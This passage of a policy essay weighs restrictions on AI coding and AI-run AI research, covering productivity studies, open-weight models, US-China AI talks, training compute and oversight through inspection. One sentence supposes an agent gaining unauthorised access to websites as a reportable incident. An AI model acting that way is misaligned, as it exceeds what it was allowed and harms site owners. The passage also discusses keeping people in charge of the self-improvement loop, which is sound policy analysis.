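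Another study of GitHub code also found that AI's share of the code was much larger than the gain in output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to spot AI-generated Python functions in more than 30 million commits. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States and that generative AI raised developers' output by 3.6%.

According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 76% of regular AI users in JetBrains' wider 2026 report said they coded faster, but 58% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI output and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it.

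Withdrawing the tools could still do more than cancel the gain. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that agents raised the number of warnings from automatic code checks by roughly 18% and the complexity of code by 39%, and that these effects persisted even where the gain in speed faded. People who lost their agents would have to maintain this more complicated code by hand. A ban on all AI coding would therefore do real harm, and more of it the longer governments wait, but the loss looks much closer to a quarter of new releases than to most software development.

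### Models that nobody can recall

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all release open-weight models that can program. American companies increasingly use DeepSeek because it is cheap, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). The harness can be freely available too, as with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that 7% of developers in JetBrains' survey used. OpenCode and an open-weight model can run together on hardware that no AI company controls.

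In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models released in the autumn, so the gap may have changed, and it may differ for coding.

Models are improving so fast that four months makes a substantial difference in ability. If the same lag holds for METR's time horizons, which double every 89 to 109 days, the best closed models can handle tasks about 2.2 to 2.6 times as long as those the best open models can handle. That might matter a great deal to a company automating its research but hardly at all to someone repairing a website.

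The lag between closed and open models limits what a rule for closed models can achieve. Suppose a government bars every closed model from coding in January, and open models stay about four months behind. By May, anyone can download a model that codes as well as the restricted ones. The rule has delayed access to that level of ability by four months, but programmers could use slightly weaker open models from the first day. Its real effect would therefore be smaller than the delay suggests, and it would disrupt their work fairly little. For a longer delay, the government would have to restrict open models too, which would remove that alternative and cause the full disruption.

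A restriction that covered open models could work for new releases, because a developer has to train a model before publishing it. It would work badly for existing models, because a government would have to find every copy. Outsiders will therefore keep at least the coding ability of the models already in circulation. Better harnesses can raise that ability somewhat without any change to the model, as they did in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment.

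The lag could also grow if closed models became harder to copy. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and copy its coding and reasoning. If such copying is important to how they keep up, OpenAI's new protections against it, or a halt at the frontier, would slow them too. But a competitor's accusation is not strong evidence of how much they depend on copying, and they could continue with their own research.

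### Whether those who abstain fall behind

Developers in China would have no reason to stop coding with AI if an American company did. ITmedia reports that around 16% of developers in Europe and the UK leave over 80% of their code to agents, and that the share is about twice as large in East Asia, led by China, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic has never officially sold Claude in China, but resellers offer access for as little as a tenth of the list price, according to Oxford China Policy Lab findings reported by The Next Web.

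Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 might make it "nearly impossible" for Chinese AI developers to use the company's latest model to speed up their work. He said this within days of the release, before anyone could have tested the limits thoroughly. Even if he was right, those developers would still have their own models.

How quickly a country would fall behind depends on what it gives up. MIRI's estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months was for a complete American pause, but a leader that gives up only AI's help with research can carry on researching. Suppose this help makes both companies 1.7 times as fast, roughly what METR's figures imply for Anthropic. Without it, the leader would still progress at 1/1.7, or 59%, of its rival's speed. The rival would then catch up after

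6 / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 15 months

A rival would take three years to catch up if AI makes research 1.2 times as fast, and a little under one year if AI makes it 2.1 times as fast. These times would be shorter if the rival's gains compounded. A single country could therefore try limiting automated research for a while without losing its lead, but it would need other countries to join before long.

In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not yet discussed such a limit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the White House uses President Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".

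Experts expect the channel to have a narrow purpose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests a likely reason to use it would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries' relations allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

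Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went a little further on 10 November, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That phrase could one day support a rule against fully autonomous AI research, but exchanging methods commits neither country to anything. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

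Earlier talks give some reason for pessimism. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that China naturally sees American proposals to limit any capability "as being a trap". Yet later in 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, so they can evidently accept a specific limit when both see the danger. But a limit on AI research would cost them much more commercially than the nuclear agreement did.

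### Using a model and building its successor

All of this makes a general ban on AI coding look unpromising, but it may not be too late for narrower restrictions. Widespread use of today's models, by millions of people, doesn't settle whether a company should let its next, stronger model build the one after it. A programmer who relies on an agent to fix bugs would lose nothing if the company that makes the agent had to keep people in charge of its own research.

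Training a frontier model also takes far more hardware than running a coding agent. Consider someone with 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest group that MIRI's proposed agreement would leave unmonitored. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1 would take

4 × 10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 20 years

Only a few companies and governments can train frontier models, and their data centres are much easier to find than copies of a model.

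This barrier gets lower over time. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed to a third each year, then in three years the same 16 chips could train a model to DeepSeek-R1's level in about nine months. Improving an existing open-weight model also takes less computation than training one from scratch. But unless something stops them, the leading developers will have advanced by then, so a small group would still be far behind.

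### What each restriction could still achieve

| What the restriction covers | Who bears the cost | What it could still achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI coding | Nearly every programmer | Slower AI research wherever people comply | People already have open-weight models |
| New frontier models only | Their developers, and users who want better tools | Keep models near today's level while it lasts | Open models catch up in months unless the rule covers them |
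| AI research inside the largest developers | A handful of companies | Slow the self-improvement loop or keep people in charge of it | Rivals outside the rule, and the need for inspectors |

Restricting all AI coding would have been far easier before programmers had the tools. Today a government would have to police millions of people to reach a few companies. The experiments on filtering training data suggest that those companies are also best able to restore a model's coding ability in private.

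A limit on new frontier models would not affect existing tools. It could be a cap on training computation like MIRI's, or a rule against training models that code better than today's. Either would have to apply before training, not just before release. Existing models would still speed up research, so better methods would accumulate while the limit was in force. A country that lifted it after two years might then see several advances at once.

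Limiting AI research inside the largest developers affects the fewest people and comes closest to the actual concern, but its success would depend on inspection. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record how they divide their computing power, how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and what their AI systems are allowed to do. Any one of these measures could be misleading on its own, but more use of AI in important decisions together with more faults in its work would be a serious warning. They also propose that governments collect some of the figures in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect commercial secrets and show the general trend, but an inspector enforcing a limit would need figures for each company.

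The stricter such a limit is, the more it would slow progress. If it removed the whole 1.7-fold speed-up, work that now takes a year would take about 20 months. A rule that only required real human direction would cause much less delay at first, because most of today's speed-up comes from researchers who use AI as an assistant. Its effect would grow as agents became able to run more of the research alone. But companies would then also have more to gain from breaking the rule, so the inspectors would need to be in place beforehand.
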